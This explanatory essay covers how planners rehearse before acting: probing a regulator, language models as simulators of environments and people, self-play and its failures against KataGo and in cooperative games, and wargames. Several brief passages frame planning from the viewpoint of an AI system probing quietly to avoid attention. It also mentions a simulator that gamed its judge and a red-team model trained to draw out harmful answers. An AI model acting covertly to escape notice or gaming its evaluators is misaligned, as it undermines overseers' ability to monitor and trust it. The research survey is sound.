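Suppose a supermarket chain wants to buy a rival with 300 shops and to predict whether the competition authority will block the deal. It could buy one shop as a test, but if an official wonders why, the authority may watch the chain more closely. Each purchase also makes the chain larger, which may make officials stricter about the next. And if the authority reviews only deals above a certain size, the chain could buy ten single shops without an objection and learn nothing about how the authority would treat a purchase of 300. Likewise, a push too weak to move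 a block reveals little about how far a harder push would slide it. The 26 per cent limit for ten clean trials would apply only to further purchases of single shops, and only if the officials' attitude hadn't changed.

A purchase large enough to trigger a review would be much more informative, but it would also be public. The chain faces the same tradeoff as the engineers with the four-legged robot, with the added risk that its probe could arouse suspicion.

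A planner may need few deliberate probes because ordinary activity already produces a great deal of data. The authority may publish its decisions, which would let the chain learn from other companies' mergers. The chain's own applications and letters show how long officials take and what they ask about. Waymo's paid rides and the drone team's slow laps supplied calibration data in much the same way. An AI system that handled a company's correspondence would see thousands of such responses in its normal work.

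This reply is convincing for routine matters such as delays, fees and paperwork, but less so for an unusual plan, because records cover only what people chose to try. If lawyers talk their clients out of doubtful mergers, a 95 per cent approval rate is a poor guide to whether a doubtful one would be approved. Ordinary actions may also be too similar to separate rival explanations, like repeated pushes of 10 newtons. For example, the authority might care about a company's share of the national market, or about competition within each town. Both theories could fit every past decision but lead to different predictions about the purchase of 300 shops.

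The chain can at least check for this before it acts by listing the theories that fit the records and what each predicts for the plan. If they all predict approval, it doesn't matter which is true. If they disagree, the chain needs a new observation, because more analysis of the same records won't settle the question. An AI system trying to avoid attention might not be able to make that observation safely.

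## Using a language model as the simulator

The drone teams had to fit only a few corrections because physicists had already worked out how things fly. Nobody has equations for how a shopping website, a company's customer database or a caretaker will respond to an action. A language model trained on enough text about them can still predict their responses, so researchers have begun to use language models as simulators.

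### How the rehearsal works

Suppose an AI agent has to buy a waterproof jacket for under £60 from an online shop and can't undo the purchase. It describes the current page to a language model in words, adds a possible action such as "select size L", and asks what the next page will show. The simulator draws its answer from

p(next observation | description of the environment, history so far, action).

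The agent adds the predicted page to the history, picks another action, and repeats these steps until it reaches the imagined purchase. It can rehearse several plans this way, estimate how well each one ends, and carry out the best. The simulator may be a separate model or the agent's own model with different instructions.

The hardest part is keeping track of what the text doesn't show. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file called report.txt. The computer may print nothing in response. If the agent tries to open the file many commands later, the simulator should return an error, even though no earlier output mentioned the deletion.

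Researchers judge these simulators in three ways. *One-step accuracy* is how often the simulator correctly predicts the next observation given the true history. *Consistency* is whether a plan made over a whole rollout still works in the real environment. *Benefit* is whether the simulator helps the agent succeed more often in the real environment.

A simulator can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model that, unlike the others in this section, does not appear to be a language model. When the goal was near, planning success rose from 78 to 84 to 94 per cent as one-step error fell. When the goal was further away, the two versions with the lowest one-step error did worse than an agent acting at random, and the one with the lowest error did worst of the three. The versions also differed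 in how much history they took in, which may explain part of the result, and each figure comes from only 50 attempts.

### Predicting the next step

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful measurement of a language model as a simulator, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-4 on about 3,000 moves from 31 text games about everyday science. GPT-4 received the complete state of the game, the player's action and usually a written set of rules, and had to produce the complete next state. When the move changed something, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9 per cent of the time.

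GPT-4 predicted up to 77.1 per cent of the changes that an action caused directly, such as a tap being on after the player turns it on, but only 49.7 per cent of those that the environment then produced by itself, such as a cup in the sink starting to fill. Its mistakes were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. On a selection of moves from the games where GPT-4 did worst, four of the researchers averaged 80 per cent and GPT-4 about 50.

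Wang and colleagues point out that at 59.9 per cent accuracy per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row is 0.599^10, or about 0.6 per cent. This is the worst case of the compounding errors described earlier, because it assumes that every step changes something and that any wrong detail ruins the plan.

*RLVR-World* (2025) trained a smaller model on the same games, using reinforcement learning to reward each correct prediction. The model's accuracy on moves that changed something reached 33.1 per cent, still well below GPT-4's 51.6 per cent in the same comparison.

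Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, got much better results with larger sets of records. They had GPT-4o act in four text environments and recorded 40,000 to 70,000 attempts in each, including failures. For a fifth environment, which consists of single calls to software tools, they used 160,000 public examples. They trained a model with only 7 billion parameters to predict the environment's next response. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the real response exactly.

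| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65 | 77 | 99.9 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 57 | 73 | 98.6 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 18 | 49 | 70.6 |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 59 | 57 | 79.1 |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

The first two environments follow fixed rules and have few possible states, so a small model can learn them almost perfectly. About 20,000 recorded attempts were enough, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones. Simulation of the shop kept improving with more data up to about 70,000 attempts, and simulation of the software tools was still improving at 160,000. A shop's search results depend on its catalogue, which the simulator was never given in full and cannot infer from general knowledge of shops.

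Exact matching can understate how good a simulator is, because two differently worded descriptions of a room may be equally correct. Prompted models probably lose some accuracy because they don't know the environment's style. GPT-5's score on the science tasks rose from 13 to 49 per cent after it saw three examples, and it is unlikely to have learned much science from them.

A looser way of scoring is to have another language model compare each prediction with the real response. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, used this method on 2,170 predictions in seven kinds of environment. The judge, GPT-5.2, gave marks for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, which the team converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The best model in each environment scored about 70 for desktop computers and external tool calls, 68 for software engineering, 62 for Android phones,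 59 for a command line, 55 for websites and 38 for web search.

These scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and the team designed both the test and the model that came first overall. That model averaged 58.7, barely ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3, and stronger models have appeared since. The order of the environments is more informative. Almost every model scored lowest on web search, because search results depend on pages that change all the time.

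Training on real interactions helped in this test too, raising the score of the smaller of the team's two models from 47.7 to 56.4. In a separate experiment, further training on the command line alone raised another model's score for web search from 20 to 32, so some of what a simulator learns about how computers respond carries over to other settings.

A simulator trained against a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's scoring. During training, the Qwen Team's model began to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team reduced the problem by checking some predictions with ordinary code.

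### Whether a whole plan survives

To measure consistency, Li and colleagues had seven AI agents attempt tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table gives average success rates. The last column gives the *consistency ratio*, which is the success rate on replay divided by the success rate when agents act in the real environment from the start.

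| Environment | Acting in the real environment | Inside the simulator | Simulator's actions replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

A ratio near 1 is impressive because the replayed plan gets no feedback, while an agent acting in the real environment sees each response before it chooses its next action. In the household tasks, agents that had never acted in the real environment did nearly as well as agents that saw its responses. In these small environments, rehearsal came close to replacing real trial and error for the agent itself.

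The simulator had learned from tens of thousands of real attempts by another agent. In the household and science tasks, it also received a full description of the starting state, which could include the contents of closed drawers. A planner in an unfamiliar building would have to discover such facts by exploring.

A high consistency ratio can also hide plans that pass in the simulator but fail in reality. On the science tasks, GPT-4-turbo succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time in the simulator, 36.6 per cent on replay and 36.8 per cent when it acted directly in the real environment, which gave a ratio of 0.99. Yet at least a quarter of the plans that passed in the simulator must have failed on replay, since 50 per cent passed and only 36.6 per cent of all plans worked. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the ratio instead as the share of successes in the simulator that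 also succeed in reality, which is the more useful measure for someone with a single attempt. By that definition, the ratio here would be at most 73 per cent.

Consistency also depends on which agent is planning. Weaker agents more often took actions that GPT-4o would not have taken, so a simulator trained on GPT-4o's attempts had fewer records of what followed. For GPT-4o-mini on the science tasks, the consistency ratio was 0.49 when the simulator was trained on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o, and 0.81 when it was trained on 1,000 attempts from each of four different agents. Even a capable agent has the same difficulty when it looks for a plan that nobody has tried, because the records may contain nothing similar.

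Even a good simulator becomes less accurate as the rollout gets longer. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) tested whether two types of language model made predictions that agreed with the state of the environment. The pass rate for one type fell from 96.8 per cent in the first five turns to 91.7 per cent after the twenty-fifth, and the rate for the other fell from 96.1 to 89.4 per cent. The decline is slow, but a failure rate of 8 to 11 per cent per check is high for a plan with many steps left.

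Long and colleagues try to reduce drift by giving the simulator a written record to consult. Their system compiles a reference book of rules and examples for the environment from old logs. During a rehearsal, it also keeps a list of what is currently true, such as which files exist, and ordinary code checks each proposed change before adding it. If a file isn't on the list, the simulator treats its existence as unknown. Plans made in this simulator were more likely to remain valid on replay than plans made in one using a single long prompt. The method needs no access to the original system, so it suits a planner who has only someone else's records, but it can't recover a rule that never affected anything in those records.

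### What looking things up adds

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that predict single steps well can also produce a whole procedure. Three models were given a screen and an action on a website or desktop computer and asked which of two screens came next. They were right 77 to 86 per cent of the time. The models then wrote complete plans, and a language model judged whether each plan agreed with the software's tutorial. Only 50 to 65 per cent of the plans did, but this rose to 85 to 95 per cent when the models were given the relevant part of the tutorial.

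The drop in scores from the first test to the second is weaker evidence about long plans than it looks. The scores aren't comparable, because guessing would have scored 50 per cent on the first test and close to nothing on the second. The tutorial was also the standard for judging the plans, so giving it to the models was somewhat like giving them the answers. Every score for plans is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests there may have been only about 20 tasks.

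The practical results are more persuasive. Retrieving tutorials during rehearsal raised agents' success by up to 23.4 per cent on a set of desktop tasks and 16.3 per cent on a set of website tasks, in relative terms. For example, a rise from 20 to 24.7 per cent would be a 23.4 per cent gain. In one task, an agent had to paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. It lost the position and got stuck without the tutorial, but used the program's command for inserting images when it had the tutorial.

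A tutorial explains how a program works but not what is in a particular user's files, so the simulator has to get that information from the real system. In Li and colleagues' tests with an online shop, most of the inconsistency came from invented search results. Starting each rollout with real results raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every step. Before predicting an action's result, the simulator can make up to six read-only queries to the real system. To predict the result of cancelling an order, for example, it might look up the customer, then the customer's account, then the policy for that kind of account. It uses short programs to work out exact results, such as the new text of an edited document, because a language model may introduce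 mistakes when copying a long document.

Looking things up one at a time takes far fewer queries than collecting everything beforehand. Suppose the answer lies at the end of a chain of three lookups, each of which points to one of ten possible next items. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most four queries. If it has to choose all its queries in advance, it must allow for 10^3 = 1,000 possible chains. The number of queries it needs to predict reliably then grows in proportion to the number of chains.

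The researchers had each agent rehearse up to 16 plans, then carry out the one that looked best. This comes close to measuring how often the first real attempt succeeds after rehearsal, which is the measure needed here. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after 16 rehearsals. The trained simulator in the middle column is the smaller of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models.

| Tasks | Simulator with a prompt only | Trained simulator | Simulator with read-only queries |
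|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 52% | 64% | 76% |
| Shop customer service | 14% | 62% | 80% |
| Everyday phone apps, hardest level | 6% | 13% | 33% |
| Office work across three programs | 7% | 33% | 42% |

Access to the facts mattered more here than training the simulator, which mattered more than careful prompting. More rehearsals also helped, especially when the simulator was good. Across all the models and tasks, going from 1 rehearsal to 16 raised success from 48 to 67 per cent with read-only queries and from 13 to 23 per cent with only a prompt.

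The "real" systems in these tests were also software built for research. In a real company, even a read-only query can have consequences. It doesn't change the data, but the system may log it, and an administrator may question why an assistant opened 400 customer records without changing any. Reading also can't show everything that writing would trigger. For example, the simulator can find the rule that refunds over £500 need a manager's approval, but it can't find out what the manager will decide.

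### Whether the agent does better

The online shop also allows a direct test of whether simulation helps, because an agent can't take back a purchase. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout before buying, and go on shopping if the simulator predicted failure. Every agent bought the right item more often. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent when it could check twice, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61 to 65 per cent with up to four checks.

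With up to 50 checks, most of this gain disappeared for some agents. GPT-4-turbo fell back to 25.6 per cent. GPT-5 fell from 53.8 per cent with four checks to 51.5, half a point above its rate with no checks. The researchers think that repeated checking leads agents into unusual situations that the simulator handles badly. Model exploitation could also explain the drop, since more checks give more chances of a false pass. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

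Agents may also use a working simulator poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* found that agents seldom consulted a simulator offered as an optional tool. When they did, they often asked unclear questions or misread the answers, and over long tasks the predictions could do more harm than good.

Training an agent to write out its predictions isn't enough to make them accurate. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a small model fine-tuned on examples of looking ahead learned to write paragraphs that resembled foresight but predicted badly. They got better results when they first trained the model on many records with summaries of what happened next. Later training rewarded it for predicting events that then occurred and for stating a level of confidence that matched its results. Anyone judging an agent's plan should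 therefore not treat a fluent account of the consequences as a sign that the agent can predict them.

Learning to predict can help an agent even if it never runs a simulation. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to predict the response to each action while they practised in the real environment. With one training method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent on household tasks and from 60.6 to 68.6 per cent in the online shop. With a better method and a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1 and 3 points. The agents still learned by real trial and error, but they learned more from each trial.

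The Qwen Team's experiments on web search show most clearly that a simulator can help train an agent even when it predicts the real environment poorly. The team's simulator predicted search less accurately than any other environment. The team had it invent consistent fictional worlds, such as one with a 2029 market for smartphones that don't exist, and trained an agent to find answers in them. The agent had to search because it couldn't already know the answers, and it was less likely to mistake invented results for facts about the real world than if the simulator had imitated a real search engine. The team also had the simulator leave part of each answer out of its search results. On a test with the real web, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained for the same number of steps on a live search engine.

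Every fact in the agent's practice was false, but the agent was learning habits that are also useful on the real web, such as opening a page instead of relying on the summary. This simulator could not have taught it what real pages said. Control over the simulation also mattered. On one test of software tools, practice in an ordinary simulation slightly lowered an agent's score, from 32.4 to 31.5 per cent, while practice with deliberately injected errors and missing results raised it to 36.1 per cent.

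### Simulated people

Many plans depend on how people respond, and language models can also simulate their responses. The simplest method is to describe a person in the prompt, such as a 60-year-old caretaker in Leeds, then ask the model a question and record its answer. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a simulated survey.

Such surveys can predict averages well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. Most of these experiments tested whether a message or piece of information changed people's answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was no lower for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply recalling the results.

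In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict the answers of particular people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the model the transcripts, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported that the model was 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

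This comparison is fairer than expecting perfect prediction, but a model could be right more often than people agree with themselves. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, but a model that knew the usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. A model with 69 per cent accuracy would reach about 77 per cent of that maximum.

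A model can also be accurate without using any information about the individual. If 80 per cent of people would give the same answer, a model that predicts it for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time. A better test is whether the model can predict which people will differ from the rest. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) applied this test in 19 studies, using simulated versions of people who had already answered hundreds of questions about themselves. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulated version averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones, and the detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of the average.

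The two studies used different people, questions and models, so they don't contradict each other. But a planner who read only that a model was 85 per cent as accurate as the people it imitated would probably expect it to imitate any one of them much better than the later study suggests.

An accurate average can still help with a plan that depends on one person. Suppose 70 per cent of caretakers would let the movers in after a polite letter, and 50 per cent after a phone call. The movers should send the letter, even though they know nothing about their own caretaker. They would still face a 30 per cent chance of refusal. A larger simulated survey would only measure that chance more precisely.

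Whether the remaining risk matters depends on whose agreement the plan needs. If 70 per cent of caretakers accept, a removal company that writes to 1,000 buildings can rely on about 700 acceptances. If five particular caretakers decide independently, a plan that needs all of them to agree has a 17 per cent chance of working (0.7^5), while one that needs any one of them has a 99.8 per cent chance (1 − 0.3^5). A planner with good averages and poor knowledge of individuals should therefore look for plans that need only one of several people to agree, though caretakers who talk to one another may all refuse together.

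To do better than the average, the movers need to know something about their own caretaker, such as what he did when the last tenant moved out. A two-hour interview might reveal this, but the people in these studies had agreed to take part, and nothing depended on their survey answers. The movers need to predict what the caretaker will do when he finds strangers holding a sofa outside his door. If they try hundreds of letters on a simulated caretaker and send the one that gets the best response, they may have picked the letter that best exploits the model's mistakes about the real caretaker.

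## Practising against a simulated opponent

The movers can't learn much about their own caretaker from a simulated one. In some contests, though, a planner doesn't need to predict its opponent, because one strategy does well against anybody. In *self-play*, an agent looks for that strategy by practising against copies or earlier versions of itself.

### Why self-play works in chess and Go

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi using only the rules and games against itself. For each position, its neural network estimates the final result and gives each move a probability. AlphaZero uses these estimates to search through likely continuations, then picks a move. When the game ends, the rules determine the score,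 which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities closer to the moves that the search preferred. AlphaZero plays randomly at first, but because it plays against itself, its opponent gets stronger as it improves.

AlphaZero is the clearest case of rehearsal replacing outside experience. With thousands of specialized processors generating games, it overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered on its own each of the 12 chess openings most popular with human players. It beat the champion shogi program by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

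AlphaZero could learn by practising against a simulated opponent partly because the simulation used the real rules of the game. Understanding AI points out that a program that wins at chess on a computer has won the real game, while one that drives a simulated car well has solved a different and probably easier problem than real driving. The simulation also scored every game correctly, so AlphaZero never learned from a wrong result.

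The other reason is that these are *two-player zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium strategy, σ*, with a guaranteed average score:

u(σ*, τ) ≥ v, for every opposing strategy τ.

Here u is the player's average score and v is a constant called the value of the game. In a balanced game v is 0, so a player who uses σ* cannot lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, σ* is to play each move a third of the time. Against someone who always plays rock, σ* wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and draws a third, and no other opponent can do better against it. σ* doesn't exploit weak opponents, but it requires no knowledge of the opponent, which is why practice against oneself can be enough.

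Simple self-play does not always find an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version of an agent always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. The latest version is always easy to beat. Idealized forms of self-play avoid this problem by practising against the whole history of past play, and their average play provably approaches an equilibrium. AlphaZero practised only against its latest version, so the proof doesn't cover it. Some researchers expected this to matter little in games like Go, where a strong player who beats a rival can usually beat the players that the rival beats.

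AlphaZero also had to generalize from a tiny sample. It trained on at most 2.9 billion positions in each game (700,000 steps of 4,096 positions), while the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) estimates that chess has about 10^47 possible positions.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. The adversary repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo. It could obtain the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

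The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it also beat the original KataGo.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
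|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much better than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

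The simulation had the right rules and exact scores, but self-play had not reached an equilibrium. KataGo had apparently had too little practice with rings because it trained against opponents like itself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness, so its record would not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues found it by training an opponent for that purpose, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training.

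The adversary also succeeded through rehearsal, but it had practised against an exact copy of its opponent. Without further training, it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other very strong Go programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in the middle of such an attack. At first the adversary almost never beat the new version, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

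| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from positions in the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, usually more than 95 per cent of the time. But the next adversary would win with a ring of a slightly different shape, even though people find all the shapes about equally easy to defend against.

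The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough varied attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. Changing the type of network did not help, so they suspect the problem lies in self-play, which gives the learner only one opponent, equally strong and reasoning in the same way.

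### Games with allies

KataGo's weakness could in principle disappear with enough of the right training. But in games that need cooperation, self-play can fail however long it runs, because there may be many good ways to cooperate and no way to tell from the rules which one other people use. For example, two agents that invent a language together will understand each other perfectly, but they almost certainly won't understand an English speaker.

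Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. To take a defended province, a player often needs one unit to attack and another, perhaps an ally's, to support it. The support order must match the attack exactly. It may not matter which ally attacks and which supports, but the plan fails if both attack or both support.

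In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play alone to train an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without conversation. In a two-player, zero-sum variant, DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78 per cent. It had not reached an equilibrium even in that variant, since an agent trained specifically against it won about 90 per cent of the time.

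A different problem arose in the seven-player game, where DORA's results depended on which agents it played against. A player who does as well as everyone else scores one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on records of human games, scored 11.0 per cent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. DORA therefore played very well among copies of itself but slightly below average among agents that played more like people. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random start. One copy of either version among six of the other scored only 3 to 8 per cent, so the two had learned incompatible ways to play.

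A later agent, Diplodocus, combined self-play with human data. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy, τ, to imitate people. During self-play, each simulated player then chose a policy π to maximize

u(π) − λD(π, τ),

where u is the expected score and D measures how far π departs from human play. A large λ produces a player who sticks to human habits, and a small one produces a player who mostly pursues the score. Diplodocus practised with a mixture of both, then used a small λ itself.

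The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

| Agent | How it practised | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play held less closely to human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
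| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

With 50 games per agent, each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. DORA scored about average for a player at the table, although it had reached a superhuman level in the two-player game. More practice would probably not have brought it to that level, because agents whose training did not keep them close to human play became worse at predicting people's moves the longer they trained.

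### Cooking with a stranger

Partners who share a goal can still hurt each other's results. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show why with a small example. In a competitive game, the agent makes the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. The person replies badly, so the agent gets 7 instead. In a cooperative game, the agent makes the move that leads to 8 points if its partner replies well. The person again replies badly, and both get 1, the worst possible result. A partner's mistakes therefore hurt both players, especially if the agent's plan assumed there would be none.

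The researchers then built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated person. Agents that had practised with a different simulated person did better, even though their practice partner was a crude imitation based on only about eight recorded games per kitchen.

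The result held with 60 real people, but less strongly. The agent that had practised with the imitation person did better than the best self-play agent in three of five kitchens and about as well in the other two. The researchers think the gap was smaller because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. In one kitchen, for example, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and waited beside it while its partner filled the bottom one. In another, it walked round in only one direction and kept colliding with its partner until the person gave way.

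*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes similar behaviour in the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, trained agents stood in a corner or kept picking up the same onion and putting it down, although they had learned every step needed to make more soup.

### A missing move

In all these games, the simulator at least allowed every move that the real players could make. Suppose an agent has practised rock-paper-scissors until it plays each move exactly a third of the time, but its real opponent learned a version with a fourth move, *well*. Well beats rock and scissors, which fall into it, and loses to paper, which covers it.

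The opponent plays well every round. The agent loses when it plays rock or scissors and wins when it plays paper, so its average score is

(−1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = −1/3.

The agent's strategy was unbeatable in rehearsal but now loses an average of a third of a point per round. A billion more practice games would only bring the agent closer to playing each move a third of the time. If the opponent plays well in only a fraction q of rounds, the average loss per round is q/3. An opponent who plays well one round in ten therefore gains an average of only one point every 30 rounds, which the agent could easily mistake for bad luck.

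Adding well to the simulator changes the agent's reply to well and also removes any reason to play rock, because well gives at least as good a result as rock against every move. The new equilibrium is to play paper, scissors and well a third of the time each. The agent that rehearsed without well was therefore playing rock in a third of its rounds, which a player who knew about well would never do.

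The movers' simulation might omit the caretaker's option to ring the landlord. If their simulated caretaker can only let them in or refuse, practising against it won't prepare them for the landlord's arrival. Armies try to find omitted moves by having people play the enemy in wargames. In markets, new moves can also appear after the rehearsal, when other traders respond to a strategy.

### Practising with many partners

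The main remedy for practising with only one opponent is to practise with a varied group. Carroll and colleagues compare this to domain randomization, except that it varies people's habits instead of friction and mass. No single simulated partner has to be accurate, as long as the group covers what real people do.

Practising with many simulated partners doesn't by itself provide variety. In the Overcooked experiments, one set of agents trained in a population whose worst performers were repeatedly replaced by altered copies of the best. With real people, these agents did no better overall than ordinary self-play agents, and both did significantly worse than an agent that had practised with a model imitating human play. The population's members had all learned by playing one another, so they could settle on the same habits.

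Later methods make the partners differ on purpose. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent with partners that follow different conventions, such as which way to walk round the kitchen. Of four agents tested with 25 people in one kitchen, only this one scored higher with them on average than an expert human partner did, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). In situations where the conventions differed, the one found by ordinary self-play was suitable about half of the time, and the agent needed the other conventions for the rest.

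An agent can also depend too much on one kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the partners and the kitchens together. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new kitchens, including several agents that had practised with varied partners. Varying both worked better than varying only the kitchens. The paper also reports better coordination with real people in a study with 73 participants.

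This is good evidence that variety helps with unfamiliar partners, but only in a game with six possible actions. For the weakness in KataGo, Tseng and colleagues recommend trying methods that maintain many different strategies, but they did not test them. Varied opponents also can't introduce a move that the simulation leaves out. For example, if a simulation of rock-paper-scissors allows only the three usual moves, even a thousand players with different habits would never play "well", a fourth move used in some versions of the game.

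### Self-play outside board games

Self-play is harder to apply to driving because simulated road users don't always behave like real ones. Understanding AI argues that this greatly limits what Waymo's cars can learn from self-play.

Computer security is better suited to practice against a simulated opponent, because attacking a copy of a program can be the same as attacking the program itself. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained one language model to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and another to resist them. The second model became more resistant than comparable models to several established attack methods.

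*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reported less success with robots. Software agents wrote programs to attack or defend a robot and revised them in response to each other. A humanoid robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack and in 10 of 40 runs (25%) with an attack and no defence. With both an attack and a defence, it reached its goal in 25 of 120 runs (21%), slightly less often than with an attack alone.

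The defence helped in some runs, which the average doesn't show. In 90 of the 120 runs, the robot faced attacks that had stopped it when it was undefended, and with the defence it reached its goal in 11 of them. In the other 30 runs, it faced attacks that had done no harm without the defence, yet it reached its goal in only 14. The defence may have made those attacks more harmful, or the results may vary from run to run.

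The attackers also learned from the defence. One later attack fed the robot false motion readings that drifted too slowly to trigger the defence. A defender who had tested only against the earlier, cruder attack would have thought the problem was solved.

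## Wargames and what they can predict

Armies have people play the enemy partly because a person, unlike a simulated opponent, can think of a move the designers left out. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a *wargame* as a model of warfare that involves no real forces, in which the decisions of opposing players affect events and events affect their later decisions. A computer simulation of combat is therefore a wargame only if people make decisions in it, though Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many people in the US Defense Department use the word for simulations without players.

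### How a game works

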